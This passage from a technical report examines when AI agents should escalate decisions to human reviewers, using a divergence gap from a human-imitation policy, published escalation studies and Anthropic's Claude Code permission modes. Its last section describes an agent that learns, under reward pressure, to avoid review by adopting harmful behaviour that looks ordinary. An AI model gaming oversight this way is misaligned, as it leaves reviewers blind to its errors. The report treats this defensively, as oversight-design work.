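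Without the KL penalty, the gap no longer measures advantage. The best policy always takes a highest-scoring action, and its gap rises to the limit set by surprise. That makes rare, harmful actions easier to catch but also creates a new kind of false alarm. If 30 suppliers are equally good and people choose among them evenly, a KL-regularized agent would keep those proportions. An agent trained without the penalty might always choose one supplier, producing a gap of ln 30, or 3.4 nats, although nothing is wrong. Grouping equivalent suppliers in step 4 would prevent this.

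A very weak penalty has nearly the same effect. With β at 0.001, a threshold of 3 nats corresponds to an advantage of 0.003, which is tiny if the reward for success is 1.

Training without the penalty doesn't necessarily move a model far. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and their models still ended closer to the base model after reinforcement learning than after tuning on demonstrations, because reinforcement learning uses outputs the model already produces. However, Sullivan and Koller prove that training on final answers alone puts no upper limit on drift from human language, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. (They measure KL(h‖π), the reverse of the trigger's direction.) In their experiments with small models, the reasoning became harder for other models to follow in the two cases where the task was new to the model, but not in the third.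 New tasks also have the fewest human records.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model. If each round reached its optimum, three rounds at β = 3 would give the same policy as one round at β = 1, and the purchasing agent would go from splitting 8 orders in 1,000 to splitting 338. The gap for a split would be only 1.67 nats measured against the latest reference, but 5.82 measured against the original imitation policy. The trigger therefore needs its own fixed copy of that original policy.

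### Signals that researchers have already tested

The obvious alternative is to let the agent decide when it needs help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation. They counted the person's choice as the correct answer, so the models were in effect judging how well they could predict people.

For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. This implicit threshold ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent, so some models would escalate most cases even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition.

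Instructions helped some models, but telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error costs four times as much as an escalation barely changed its share of correct escalation decisions (62.0 to 63.9 percent). Adding extended reasoning raised the share to 78.8 percent. Training the model to work through the costs raised it to 100 percent when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the share fell to about 84 percent, which suggests that the arithmetic is easier to teach than estimating the probability of error.

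Two other systems escalate on the model's uncertainty. In both, the "expert" is a larger language model, not a person.

| System and task | Small model alone | With escalation | Larger model alone | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDAct, simulated household tasks | 68.3% | 80.8% | 78.3% | About 15% of steps |
| Self-escalation, programming tasks | 62.3% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 37% of tasks |

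*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) passes a single step to the larger model when the small one is too unsure of its action. Calling the larger model at random, with a similar budget, reached 77.0 percent, so most of the improvement came from involving the larger model. Uncertainty about the action predicted bad steps better than uncertainty about the reasoning (an AUROC of 0.710 against 0.596), though another AI model had decided which steps were bad. Counting the different meanings among sampled actions was hardly better than chance, at 0.545. That count uses one model's samples without comparing them with anyone else's, so the result is little evidence about step 4, but it does show that grouping alone isn't a useful alarm.

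In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) updates an estimate of success while a small model is still writing and hands the task to a larger model if the estimate drops too low. The estimate had an AUROC of 0.758. The larger model also failed on 44.3 percent of the tasks that the small one got wrong, so even perfect escalation would have reached only 83.3 percent accuracy. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failures the same signals as successes. As the share of such failures rose to 30 percent, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent and the system escalated less often.

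An agent that has learned to split orders is quite sure of what it is doing, so a trigger based on low confidence would miss it. A trigger based on divergence from human imitation could catch it. Confidence is the better signal when an agent doesn't know how to handle a choice that people also make.

### How one product decides when to ask

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists two ways to avoid the approval fatigue this causes: a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, and a setting that skips all permission prompts, which the company calls unsafe in most situations.

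In auto mode, now the default on several plans, a second model, instead of the user, reviews each action. Anthropic says this model, a classifier, is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

These descriptions cover what an action could do, and none mentions how likely a person would be to take it. The two approaches would work well together, because a classifier of this kind could pick out the actions worth 59 samples, and the gap could add a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on recognising the type of harm. These documents come from one company and don't show what other developers do.

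### Setting the threshold

A company should set the threshold on held-out decisions, meaning cases that neither policy saw in training, because the imitation policy's probabilities would look more accurate on cases it has memorised than they are on new ones. The company can also use the held-out records to check whether people took the actions that the imitation policy rates at 5 percent about 5 percent of the time.

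The company can then run the agent on these cases without carrying out its proposals, have reviewers judge proposals at every level of the gap, and fit the regression that turns the gap into a probability of error. Shaikh proves that at the break-even point, miscalibration adds a loss of at most the cost of an error times the average miscalibration. If an error costs 1,000 and the probabilities are off by half a percentage point on average, the added loss could be as much as 5 per decision, which equals the cost of a review.

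The threshold will need to move as the agent and its work change. Kiyani and colleagues adjust theirs after each case in which help proved useful. If the case was above the threshold, they raise it slightly. If the case was below the threshold and a random check found it, they lower the threshold, because the system would have missed the case without that check.

The cost rule accounts for the stakes of a decision, which are lower when the decision can be reversed. Suppose the company can cancel an order for free within a day and notices nine in ten errors by then. An error that would have cost 1,000 now costs 100 on average, and under the regression used earlier, the threshold rises from 2.1 to 5.1 nats. A bank transfer for the same amount keeps the 2.1-nat threshold because the company can't cancel it in the same way.

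It's safer to escalate when either the gap or novelty is high than to add the two into a single score. In a combined score, a very small gap could cancel out a very strange situation, so the case of the supplier on the sanctions list could go unreviewed. The novelty threshold should be lower for costly or irreversible actions. The samples also help a little in detecting novelty, because the imitation policy's proposals spread over many groups when it is uncertain.

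### Keeping the trigger out of the reward

This calibration assumes that the agent's training took no account of the trigger. If the reward falls whenever a decision goes to a reviewer, the agent learns to avoid review. It will do this partly by behaving better, but it may also learn equally harmful behaviour that looks more ordinary. The old threshold and regression would then no longer apply, and a dashboard that counts only alarms would show an improvement even though the number of bad decisions hadn't fallen.

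The penalty can be implicit. If a held decision counts as a failure or uses up the time allowed for a task, the agent still loses reward. Training on outcomes can also weaken an agent's own habit of asking. *PRIOR* (2026) studied tool use, a closely related behavior, and found that habits poorly matched to task success were less likely to persist through such training.

The simplest precaution is to leave escalation out of the reward and score an approved decision as if it had never been reviewed. A company that wants fewer escalations can raise the threshold or improve the imitation policy instead. It should also audit some decisions at random, and keep the results out of training, to check whether fewer escalations mean fewer mistakes.
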